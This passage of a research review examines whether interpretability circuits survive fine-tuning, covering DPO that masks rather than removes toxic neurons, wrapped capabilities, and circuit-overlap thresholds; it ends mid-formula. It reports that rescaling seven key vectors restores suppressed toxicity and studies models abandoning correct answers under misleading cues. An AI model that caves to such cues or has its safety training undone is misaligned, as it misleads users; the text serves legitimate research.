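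Fine-tuning seems unlikely to rotate the residual stream much. It starts from the base model's weights, and every layer reads from and writes to the same stream, so a rotation would require all the layers to change together. The SAE evidence supports this, because a dictionary with fixed directions would stop working after a large rotation. The failure on the first Gemma 2B could come from a rotation or a more thorough change, and fitting a rotation between the base and chat versions would help distinguish the two.

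Directions can rotate more easily inside a single component than in the residual stream. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) argues that when two weight matrices act one after the other, training tends to rotate the space between them, because this leaves the model's performance intact and the usual constraints on fine-tuning penalize it only slightly. An attention head's V and O matrices are such a pair, so a direction measured between them could rotate a long way without changing what the head does. It is therefore safer to compare directions in the residual stream.

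A low cosine for a few features is different from a low cosine for all of them. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) took SAEs from three language models and continued training them on versions of the models that also accept images. They treated a feature as changed if it was active on images and its cosine with its old direction was in the lowest quarter. Further tests identified features in this group that respond to spatial questions. Removing one of the strongest lowered accuracy on the questions it responded to by 10 to 15 points on average, with little effect on general questions about images. But some features will be in the lowest quarter even if all of them barely moved, or if the whole space rotated. Fitting one rotation to the entire space first, and then looking for features that still disagree, would separate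 changes in individual features from a rotation of the whole space.

The rotation needs to be tested separately, because it is flexible enough to make unrelated directions look somewhat similar. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, a rotation has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. In the study of rotated steering vectors, the best rotation gave a similarity of 0.77 in the late layers, but it still gave 0.40 after the researchers shuffled the data so that nothing truly corresponded. A fair comparison would fit the rotation on text unrelated to the circuit, then apply it to the circuit's directions.

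## The same behaviour, and circuits that remain but are not used

If training rotated a model's whole activation space and adjusted every layer that reads from it to match, all the feature directions would change but the outputs would stay the same. By the behaviour criterion, the model would count as unchanged.

There is a good case for judging sameness by behaviour, as users do. A company that updates its support chatbot wants to know whether it still states the refund policy correctly, and has little reason to care which attention heads produce the answer. Anyone can compare behaviour without access to a model's weights, or between models with different architectures. The comparison also doesn't require choosing a cut-off for edges, fitting a map from activations to variables or training a dictionary, each of which can reverse the conclusion. The other criteria depend on behaviour too,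 because a circuit is always a circuit for some task, and researchers measure faithfulness by comparing outputs.

Two different circuits can give the same answers on every tested input. A circuit can also remain in the model with its weights almost unchanged but have no effect on the outputs.

### Different circuits behind the same answers

The mirrored toy network matches the original on every possible input, but more often two circuits agree only on the inputs in the test set. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) deliberately built such a case in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They pretrained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter a and 0.1% for b. They then fine-tuned the models to count b, in some runs using only strings that had exactly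 one more b than a.

A model can get all those strings right by counting the b's, or by the shortcut of counting the a's as before and adding 1. Both methods give 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but if the string has four a's and two b's, the shortcut still gives 5 when the right answer is 2. The fine-tuned models did well only on strings with one more b than a's, as expected if they used the shortcut. When 30% of the pretraining examples had asked for the number of b's, the models learned to count b's properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

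Testing on strings without the fixed gap exposes the shortcut. But to choose those strings, the tester must already suspect this shortcut, which is a hypothesis about the model's internals. So a tester can apply the behaviour criterion without a theory of the internals, but needs one to choose good tests.

### Capabilities under a wrapper

A model that counts the a's and adds 1 has also kept its old ability, although it no longer outputs the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. If f is the pretrained computation that counts the a's and g is the wrapper that adds 1, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)). The fine-tuned model resembles the switched-off toy network, in which the hidden unit still worked but did not affect the output.

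One of their three tests for the old ability was pruning, or deleting neurons (the hidden units of an MLP layer). After fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the accuracy on counting a's and lowered accuracy on the new task. Another test was training linear probes on the intermediate layers. The probes could still recover the number of a's in most settings, except in models that had seen few b examples in pretraining and were fine-tuned at a tenth of the pretraining rate.

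The third test, *reverse fine-tuning*, trains the model on its old task again and measures how quickly the ability returns. Models that had seen many b examples in pretraining relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Those that had seen few, and had therefore tended to learn the shortcut, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had been pretrained to count b's and then learned to count a's took 4,500, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The old ability therefore gave a head start, but a fairly modest one for the models that had seen few b examples, even though the wrapper explanation fits them best.

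They repeated the experiment with models that write short children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop writing plot twists. In four of the six fine-tuned models, 31% to 69% of stories still had a twist before any reverse fine-tuning, so these models provide little evidence about whether a suppressed ability persists. In the other two, the share had fallen to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. When the researchers trained one of these two to write twists again, the share rose to 56% after 30 iterations, against 31% for the control. After 3,000 iterations the control had caught up, with 81% against the fine-tuned model's 75%. Having had the ability before helped only early in retraining, so a revival test that runs too long will miss the advantage.

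### Toxic neurons that DPO left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar after preference training. They studied how DPO makes GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model, less likely to produce insults and swearing. Their analysis starts from the output of an MLP layer,

MLP(x) = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where x is the residual stream at one token and σ is the layer's non-linear function. Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines when the neuron is active, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activity.

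The researchers trained a linear probe that separated toxic comments from others with 94% accuracy, then looked for the value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Several of these raised the probability of swear words or insults. Subtracting a multiple of one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the model's toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies from 0.453 to 0.305. Training the model with DPO on about 24,000 pairs of continuations instead lowered the score to 0.208.

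Yet DPO had barely changed the weights. Each part of the model, including the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The toxic neurons became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which the researchers call an offset. Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and the stream at some token is (2, 1), so the neuron's input is 2. An offset of (−2.5, 0) makes the input −0.5, and the neuron's activation drops almost to zero although its weights are unchanged.

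To check this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in the DPO model. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, while the model's performance on Wikipedia text stayed the same. They conclude that DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. The parts and behaviour criteria therefore give different results here, because the toxic neurons survived DPO but much of the toxic behaviour did not.

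This shows that the neurons can still cause toxic output, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that separately in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each of four pretrained models, they set the activity of the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction to its average level after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked only by quieting these neurons, this change would reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

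| Model | Toxicity before DPO | With the 256 toxic neurons at their post-DPO level | With four wider groups at their post-DPO level | After DPO | Share of DPO's drop due to the 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

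Lee and colleagues' explanation accounts for the largest share of the effect in the model on which they developed it, but even there it covers only a quarter. Yang and colleagues found the rest in small shifts across all the MLP neurons. The shifts in slightly more than half of the neurons (52% to 58%) pushed the stream away from toxicity, and the shifts in the others pushed it towards toxicity. The four wider groups in the table contain the neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity. Some of these neurons write towards toxicity and became less active, while others write against it and became more active, and each kind splits by whether its activity was positive or negative before DPO. Together, the four groups sometimes reduce toxicity more than DPO does, because by definition they leave out every neuron whose shift increased it. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*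 (2026) also reports that DPO makes small, diffuse changes across many tokens and layers, whereas a method designed to erase toxic representations concentrates its changes on the toxic tokens in the deeper layers.

The later work changes the explanation but not the main conclusion. Value vectors in all four models kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions, and Yang and colleagues describe the harmful abilities as thinly masked. But if toxicity depends a little on each of very many neurons, the finding that the most toxic ones survived covers only a small part of what produces toxicity. Yang and colleagues' account may also be too simple, since it treats toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron often pushed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another.

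### Following cues in plain text and in chat

In the cases so far, training suppressed a behaviour. Gupta and colleagues studied one that further training seems to create. In this behaviour, which they call caving, a model switches away from a right answer because of a misleading cue. Besides a user's suggestion, the cues were a made-up earlier reply in which the model seems to have chosen the wrong option, an irrelevant detail about that option, and an example in which the same question appears with the wrong answer marked as correct. In three of the five models, the eight heads that reversed 69% to 92% of the switches handled all four kinds of cue. In the two models where the researchers left out one kind of cue when choosing heads, the chosen heads reversed 60% to 98% of the switches caused by that cue. The other two of the five models matched this pattern less closely. In Gemma-2-2b,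 seven heads reversed 80% of the switches caused by a suggested answer, and in Qwen-2.5-14B the top eight reversed only 44%.

To test whether alignment training created this behaviour, one can ask a base model and its aligned descendant the same questions. The result depends on the prompt's format. Chat format uses special markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's, while a plain-text prompt is a single passage that ends where the answer should begin. The table gives the share of right answers that each model abandoned when given the cue, counting only questions that both models got right without it.

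| Model | Chat format, base | Chat format, aligned | Plain text, base | Plain text, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |

Alignment seems to add the bias in all four models when the questions are in chat format, but mostly not when they are in plain text. The base models had rarely seen the chat markers, and without a cue they answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in that format. Each chat comparison therefore rests on 31 to 51 questions, on which the base models rarely switched answers. Plain text, which suits both base and aligned models, gives 93 to 207 questions per comparison. In that format, the aligned versions of Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B switch less often than the base versions, and the difference in Gemma-2-2b is not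 significant. OLMo-2 is the only model whose aligned version still switches more often. That difference is significant when the highest-scoring option letter counts as the answer, but not when the model writes its answer out.

The chat comparison is misleading about where the bias came from, but the base model's bias is much weaker in chat format than in plain text. Gupta and colleagues also measured *susceptibility*, the rise in the probability of the cued option, which can be computed even for questions the model gets wrong. On a fixed set of 383 questions, the cue raised that probability in the Llama base by 0.31 in plain text and 0.06 in chat format. In the SFT version of the Tulu-3 model, tested in chat format, it rose by 0.47.

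Very little is needed to elicit susceptibility to the cue in chat format. The SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, chose the cued option on 80% of a fixed set of cued questions. On the same questions, base models fine-tuned on 200 generic assistant examples, none with a cue, chose it 86% to 94% of the time, and those fine-tuned on 200 coding examples chose it 81% to 91% of the time. Even without fine-tuning, putting eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question raised the rate from 22% to 69%. The same dialogue, written as questions and answers without the chat markers, did not increase susceptibility.

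The dialogue experiment gives the best evidence that the circuit was already in the base model, because it changed no weights. The researchers patched six heads. Three of them, called readers, mostly attend to the letter of the cued option. The other three, called writers, mostly attend elsewhere but have a large effect on the answer. Patching all six undid 53% of the switches that the dialogue had caused, and nearly all of this effect came from the writers. Patching random sets of six heads undid at most 7%.

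The weight-copying results also support this conclusion. With the base model's query and output weights copied into these six heads, the Tulu-3 SFT model chose the cued option on 81% to 82% of the questions, compared with 80% before the copy. The method can detect a change, since copying the SFT model's first twelve layers into the base model raised the rate from 21% to 90%. However, the copied heads still take input from the aligned model's other layers, and the copies covered only some of the weights. The result therefore supports the claim that training did not build the cue-following into these heads, but it leaves open what training changed elsewhere.

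One change came from the last stage of training. Between the DPO and RL checkpoints of the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 pipelines, susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, usually by less than 0.1. To find out where this came from, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints. An attention pattern is the set of weights with which a head draws on each token. They ran one checkpoint on a prompt but gave it, in six middle layers, the patterns that the other checkpoint had produced on the same prompt. All the other computation used the model's own weights. If S is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

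M = (S with the swap − S without it) / (S of the other checkpoint − S without the swap).

If one checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.20 and the other 0.30, and the swap brings the first to 0.27, then M is 0.7. For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo-2-7B. The models still answered correctly when there was no cue. Most of what RL added therefore seems to be in the attention patterns of the middle layers, just below the layers with the reader heads.

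The controls make it harder to say exactly where the change occurred. The researchers had required in advance that the six chosen layers move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. Tulu did not meet this requirement, because some random sets of layers moved 63% to 74%, as much as the chosen six. Those sets all included layer 17, which contains the main writer head. Without that layer, all 20 new random sets per pipeline moved less than 30%. But layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68%, and the researchers tested its role on the same questions where they had first noticed it. The safest reading is that RL strengthened the cue's effect somewhere in a stretch of middle layers that includes the circuit.

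Gupta and colleagues list thirteen preset rules that their results did not meet. In another test, they scaled attention to the cue until one checkpoint's readers attended to the cued letter as often as the other's. By their rule, this had to move at least 60% of the difference in all four cases, but in one it moved 51%. They recorded the rules in their own log, with no outside timestamp. The tests of where RL acts use one pair of models per pipeline, and most of the study uses multiple-choice questions in English. They found no change from RL at 70 billion parameters, but this is a weak test because that RL run altered the weights 45 times less than the one at 8 billion.

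### Does surviving require being used?

Suppose fine-tuning leaves every weight in a circuit unchanged, but no prompt that users send will activate the circuit again. One can reasonably say that the circuit is gone. The account of mechanisms that Williams and colleagues use defines a mechanism partly by the phenomenon it produces, and the remaining parts no longer produce one. Dropping the requirement of use could also make the definition too broad, because a large network probably contains many sets of parts that could do a given task if the rest of the network were different. Few people would want to count them all as circuits for that task.

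The opposite answer is that a circuit survives if it would do its job under the right conditions, since no circuit works all the time. The heads that carry cues have nothing to carry when a prompt doesn't contain a cue, but nobody would say that the circuit disappears between prompts. The dispute is then about which conditions count. Most of GPT-2's toxicity is gone after DPO if only ordinary prompts count, but all of it is still there if one may also rescale seven key vectors.

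If a change of prompt brings a behaviour back, most people would accept that the circuit survived, since the model itself has not changed. The cue-following circuit in the Llama base is therefore an easy case, because plain text activates it. Larger interventions are harder to judge. The more an experimenter has to change to restore a behaviour, the more of the result may be due to the change itself, and with enough training any sufficiently large model could learn to do almost anything. So it seems better to treat survival without use as a matter of degree and to report how large a change was needed. For example, "the heads are intact, the behaviour is absent in chat format, and eight turns of dialogue restore it" is more informative than "survived" or "did not survive".

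Which answer is more useful depends on who is asking. Someone shrinking a model can delete parts that no longer affect its outputs on any input it will receive. But a developer who releases the weights of a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has to consider what remains in it, because other people can fine-tune it.

### Dormant or absent

A circuit that does nothing on ordinary inputs may be dormant, so that a small change would bring it back, or it may be gone. Changing the format of the prompt is the easiest test and gives the clearest positive result, because it doesn't involve editing weights or activations. A negative result proves little, since a prompt that hasn't been tried might still activate the circuit.

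Researchers can also intervene inside the model, as Lee and colleagues did with the key vectors. This can cause a false revival, in which the output comes back but the ability doesn't. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) demonstrated this in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, using a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. In the main case, two of the features, A and B, lay in opposite directions on the same axis. The researchers trained the network to stop reporting B while keeping the compression step fixed. They then used AUROC to measure how well the output for B distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. AUROC is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random input without it, so 0.5 is chance.

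After suppression the AUROC was 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias that sets the threshold for reporting B, raised it to 0.815, so suppression had only hidden much of the ability. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score also made the output for B much larger, but the AUROC was 0.159 because the output was strongest when A was present and B was absent. Testing only inputs with B would have wrongly suggested that the feature was back.

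When Samanta and colleagues also trained the compression step, at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. The score of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511, which looks like real erasure, although more flexible predictors could still detect some trace of B. Their work suggests checking any revival in a language model by testing whether the behaviour returns where the base model showed it and nowhere else. Lee and colleagues found unchanged performance on Wikipedia text, which is partial evidence of this kind, since a model that had started swearing everywhere would have done worse.

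Brief training is the most common test and the easiest to misread, because it can also teach an ability from scratch. It needs a control that never had the ability, like the story model that had not seen twists. A good control would also share the rest of the model's history, which is rarely possible with a released language model. For example, nobody has a Llama base without the cue-following circuit to fine-tune on the same 200 examples. Patching partly makes up for the missing control by showing that the behaviour runs through the same heads after training.

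A dormant circuit can decay, so even a clear test result holds only for the time of the test. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent ways, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of these forms. In one setting, where the fine-tuning text left out half of the forms, the models soon stopped producing the missing ones. They could still interpret those forms correctly in a prompt and use them to predict what came next. This ability lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps and then deteriorated.

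Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to two kinds of change in the weights. The training signal pushes steadily against producing the deleted forms, so with learning rate η the weights move a distance of about ηt in t steps. The signal doesn't push for or against understanding those forms, so the relevant weights only drift at random and move about η√t. Moving a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps with a steady push and (D/η)² steps with random drift. Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the behaviour take 3 times as long to disappear and the underlying ability 9 times as long. Their experiments at three learning rates fit this prediction. This explanation would also help explain why Jain and colleagues' probes lost the old ability only at the higher rate.

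They found the same order of events in a transformer pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Its French output stopped well before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. When the researchers added French back to the training data before the deterioration, the model recovered it immediately. When they added it back later, the model relearned French much less well. The same revival test on the same model can therefore give different results depending on when it is run. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, can speed up the loss, and a pull towards the pretrained weights can delay or prevent it. All these experiments used SFT on a narrower range of text than the model had seen in pretraining. Two code-writing models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters lost the behaviour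 before the ability only in some cases.

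## How much overlap is enough

Further training changes almost every weight, so the circuit in a base model rarely matches the one in its descendant exactly. Researchers have to decide how close a match counts as the same circuit. They need a threshold for cosine similarities and interchange accuracies too, but there is more evidence about where to set it for lists of parts. The usual measure for comparing these lists is the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two top-10 lists with 8 heads in common contain 12 different heads, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67.

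### Moving the cut-off

*Rewired or Gated?* fixes its thresholds in advance, which makes it easy to see how much its conclusions depend on them. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on prompts that contradict something the model has memorised. One prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then gives the model a sentence about his sport to complete. The base models followed the false statements 65% to 87% of the time, and the tuned models 22% to 37%.

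The question was whether tuning had *rewired* the circuit, so that largely different heads now made the choice, or *gated* it, so that the same heads made it with different strengths. The researchers called an overlap above 0.6 high and one below 0.3 low, and combined three measurements in a decision table:

| Overlap of heads | Overlap of edges | Change in behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
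| High | High | Small | No real change |
| High | High | Large | Strict gating |
| High | Low | Large | Gating with rewired edges |
| Low | Low | Large | Rewiring |

They scored each head by how much a small change in its output would shift the balance between the memorised answer and the false one. For edges they used the same gradient-based method as Wang and colleagues. They then compared the 50 highest-scoring edges, out of 87,000 to 390,000 depending on the model. The table below also gives the edge overlap at other cut-offs.

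| Family | Heads | Top 10 edges | Top 50 edges | Top 100 edges | Top 1,000 edges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 | Strict gating |
| Qwen | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Gating, edges ambiguous |
| Gemma | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Gating, edges ambiguous |

Edge overlap is high in all three families for the top 10 edges, but only in Llama for the top 50. The researchers say it would be low in all three for the top 1,000, although the values there, 0.35 to 0.47, fall between low and high by their own bands.

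Even at a fixed cut-off, small differences can change the label. Llama's overlap is 0.61 because the two lists share 38 of their 50 edges. With 37, the overlap would have been 0.59 and Llama would not have counted as strict gating. Qwen's 0.60 for heads is an average over two lists, the ten heads that pull most towards the prompt and the ten that pull most towards memory. The base and tuned models share 8 heads on one list and 7 on the other. One fewer on either would have lowered the average to about 0.55, a middling overlap for which the decision table has no row. When the researchers ranked Qwen's heads by a single score instead, the overlap was 0.82 among the top 10 and 0.54 among the top 20.

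Fixing the cut-off in advance stops researchers from choosing one that gives the answer they want, but it doesn't make the cut-off right. They could instead keep as many edges as it takes to reproduce, say, 80% of each model's performance, as Tigges and colleagues did. *Rewired or Gated?* doesn't report the faithfulness of its 50 edges, so it is unclear whether they form a working circuit in either model. Those 50 edges are at most 0.06% of all edges, whereas Wang and colleagues kept 5%.

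Some measures need no cut-off. The rank correlation between the base and tuned models' scores across all edges was 0.69 to 0.72 in every family, but most of those edges hardly matter. Rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of each list, was 0.83 for Llama and Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. This measure groups Gemma with Llama, whereas comparing the top 50 edges gave Gemma the same label as Qwen.

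The rule that the verdict depends on heads, with edges only refining it, is also questionable. If tuning had replaced all of the top 50 edges and left the heads alone, the verdict would still have been gating. The reason for the rule is that edge lists can vary a lot between searches of an unchanged model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports 330 searches of GPT-2 small with varying settings, in which only 7 edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. If edges could change the verdict, researchers would often report rewiring when the model hadn't changed.

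A circuit consists of components and connections, and the same components can do a different job when the connections change. In an induction circuit, the later head has to read what the earlier one wrote. If training removed that connection but both heads stayed important for other reasons, the lists of important heads before and after training would match perfectly even though the induction circuit was gone. These lists also leave out the MLP layers, so a change in what those layers contribute could show up only in the edges. A better rule would measure how much edge lists vary when nothing has changed, and count only the difference beyond that.

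The table also has no row for low overlap with unchanged behaviour, the case in which the parts and behaviour criteria disagree. The verdict depends on the prompts too. When the false statement came in a longer passage with supporting detail, Llama followed it 98% of the time before tuning and 95% after, so with those prompts the same two models would have shown almost no change to explain.

The conclusion about gating has better support than the overlaps. In each family, only two or three heads switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory, and amplifying or suppressing the selected heads moved the answers in the predicted direction in all 36 tests.

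### What to compare an overlap with

An overlap of 0.6 means little until we know what to expect from unrelated circuits, and from the same circuit measured twice.

Chance is the lowest bar. In *Rewired or Gated?*, 95% of random pairs of top-10 head lists had an overlap of about 0.05 or less, which is one shared head. For edges, if each of two random sets contains a share p of all the edges, their expected overlap is about

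p / (2 − p),

which is 0.03 for p = 5% and 0.33 for p = 50%. Large circuits therefore overlap more for no interesting reason. In the anchoring study by Owusu and colleagues, the overlap between Llama-3.1-8B's circuits for low and high anchors rose from 0.53 among the top 1% of edges to 0.71 among the top 50%, but chance rose from 0.005 to 0.33 over the same range.

Two circuits can easily overlap more than chance predicts just by sharing components that contribute to many tasks. It is more informative to compare the circuit with one for an unrelated task in the same model. This comparison made the overlap in Gupta and Gupta's grounding study meaningful, because the heads listed for grounding included none of those listed for answering from memory.

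A rise in overlap can look like evidence of a shared circuit until you compare it with the overlap between unrelated tasks. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied small code-writing models trained so that most of their weights are zero, to test whether having fewer non-zero weights pushes a model to use one circuit for all phrasings of a task. The overlap between circuits for different phrasings rose as the weights became sparser. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, and became about as high as the overlap between phrasings of one of the tasks, choosing between single and double quotation marks.

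Another baseline is the overlap between one model's circuits under different prompts. Owusu and colleagues used prompts that mention a number on a slot machine, then ask a factual question with nine possible answers. The Jaccard overlap in edges was 0.47 to 0.49 between the base and instruction-tuned circuits, and only slightly higher, 0.49 to 0.55, between a single model's low-number and high-number circuits. Neither range is high by the bands in *Rewired or Gated?*, so if we required high overlap, a model's circuit would not count as the same after one number in the prompt changed.

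A prompt can have a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small for choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, one circuit for each sentence. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. Comparing a base model on one group with its descendant on the other would make the circuit seem to have been replaced, even if training had changed nothing. Rewording does not always have this effect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, circuits found on reworded datasets had an average overlap of 0.80. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second study found circuits from scores averaged over many prompts and did not reword the verb task.

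Repeating the search on one model, with the same kind of prompt, shows how much circuits differ because of the search itself. One widely used method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and drops those that matter little. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* gives the most useful figures, because they cover both Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For each task, the researchers made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit on each. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of these circuits from the same model.

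| Task | Base model against itself | Instruction-tuned model against itself |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a later year | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Naming the recipient of a gift | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.66 | 0.69 |

If a researcher searched each model once on the first task, an overlap of 0.35 between them would be typical even if tuning had not changed the circuit. *Rewired or Gated?* reports a similar edge overlap of 0.39 for Qwen. The noise in that study could be smaller or larger, since the models and cut-offs differ, but the 0.39 alone is not enough to tell whether tuning changed any edges that matter.

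These figures may make circuit discovery look worse than it is. On the second and third tasks, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 80% of the prompts, so some of the instability may come from circuits that did not work. GPT-2 small's circuits were much more faithful, and their overlaps were 0.67 and 1.00. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under this test is above 0.8. *Rewired or Gated?* counts 0.6 as high, but it compares circuits across two models, while the 0.8 threshold applies to one.

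Better scoring can reduce the noise. The usual method averages the gradients over the steps between the two prompts, while Wu and colleagues weight the gradient at each step by how far the activation moved in that step. With this change, the circuits found on different samples of the same data overlapped at least as much as before.

A comparison between a base model and its descendant could use all of this. The researcher would search both models on many resampled datasets and compute three averages: the overlap among the base circuits, the overlap among the later circuits, and the overlap A between base and later circuits. If A is about as high as the other two, the search cannot detect a change. To express A on a common scale, one could take the average overlap W within the models and the overlap U with an unrelated task, and calculate

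(A − U) / (W − U).

The result is 1 if the circuits overlap as much between the two models as within each model, and 0 if they overlap no more than circuits for different tasks. In the anchoring study, A is about 0.48, and the overlap between low and high anchors, about 0.52, can serve as W. Using chance overlap as U gives a result of 0.92. If an unrelated task had given an overlap of 0.40, the result would be 0.67. Owusu and colleagues did not measure overlap with an unrelated task, so we can't say which result is closer to the truth.

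### When overlap and faithfulness come apart

Overlap counts every connection equally, although a circuit may depend on a single one, so a broken circuit can score higher than a working one. The network that returns the larger of two numbers has four connections. A circuit without the connection from the hidden unit to the output shares three of the four, an overlap of 0.75, which is high by the bands above, but it always returns b. The mirrored network shares three of five connections with the original, an overlap of only 0.60, and gives the right answer on every input.

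Owusu and colleagues therefore also measured whether circuits can replace each other. They followed Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, whose *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced the integrated-gradient version of edge scoring and called for going beyond overlap when looking for mechanisms. Owusu and colleagues took the top 5% of edges from one version of a model, base or instruction-tuned, and measured how much of the anchor's effect those edges recovered in the other version. A value of 1 means the edges recovered the whole effect. Random sets of edges recovered none of it.

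| Model tested | Low anchor, own edges | Low anchor, other version's edges | High anchor, own edges | High anchor, other version's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.89 | 1.86 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The overlap between the base and instruct circuits was 0.47 to 0.49 in every comparison, but the borrowed edges recovered from 17% to 186% of the effect. The overlap can't explain that range because it barely varies. Transfer is also uneven within a single model. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the low-anchor edges recovered 46% of the high anchor's effect, while the high anchor's own edges recovered 107%.

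Owusu and colleagues also averaged recovery over circuits of every size, from no edges to all of them. On this average, the edges from the other version scored between 0.90 and 0.99, and random sets scored at least 0.25. The average makes transfer look almost perfect despite the failures in small circuits, because nearly any ranking does well once it includes a large share of the edges.

Two circuits can also share few edges and both be faithful. This can happen when a model has two routes to an answer, either of which is enough, and two searches each find a different one. Low overlap between the circuits found in a base model and its descendant could therefore mean that training moved the computation from one route to the other, or just that the searches found different routes. Testing both circuits in both models would help to distinguish these cases, because if training moved the computation,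 the old circuit should do much worse in the later model.

A threshold for faithfulness is also hard to set, because faithfulness is a ratio and small errors look large when the effect is small. Wu and colleagues found that, for one sentence, a circuit of 31 edges missed the model's behaviour by 27%, while larger circuits missed it by up to about 80 times its size because the behaviour was close to zero. In the anchoring study, the low anchor shifted the relevant score by only 0.12 in the Llama base model, compared with 3.69 in the tuned Qwen model. The Llama figures for the low anchor are therefore less reliable than the others, and reporting the absolute error next to each ratio would help.

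### New heads or stronger heads

Cut-offs cause a similar problem for claims that training built something new as for claims about how much of an old circuit remains. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that training for reasoning makes new attention heads emerge. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-trained, and studied descendants trained by SFT, GRPO and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. They searched for circuits on competition mathematics problems, kept the top 5,000 edges, then dropped those that scored below 0.1. They counted a head as emergent if it appeared in the later model's circuit but not in the base model's.

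The base circuit had 56 heads. Distillation added 32, SFT added 34, and GRPO added 19 or 20 depending on the training data. About two-thirds of the base heads stayed in the circuit after distillation, so the overlap (shared heads divided by all heads in either circuit) was roughly 0.42. Park and colleagues conclude that distillation and SFT add specialised heads to the existing circuit, while GRPO adds heads and then drops those that don't help.

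A head can enter the list of emergent heads without becoming much stronger. If its only edge scores 0.09 before training and 0.11 after, it crosses the cut-off and counts as emergent. Another head that goes from 0.01 to 0.08 is left off the list because it is still below the cut-off, even though its score is eight times higher.

Park and colleagues also used a graded measure. It takes a head's importance I, the sum of the absolute scores of the edges that leave it, as a share of the total for all heads, and compares the two models:

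E = (I_after − I_before) / (I_after + I_before + ε),

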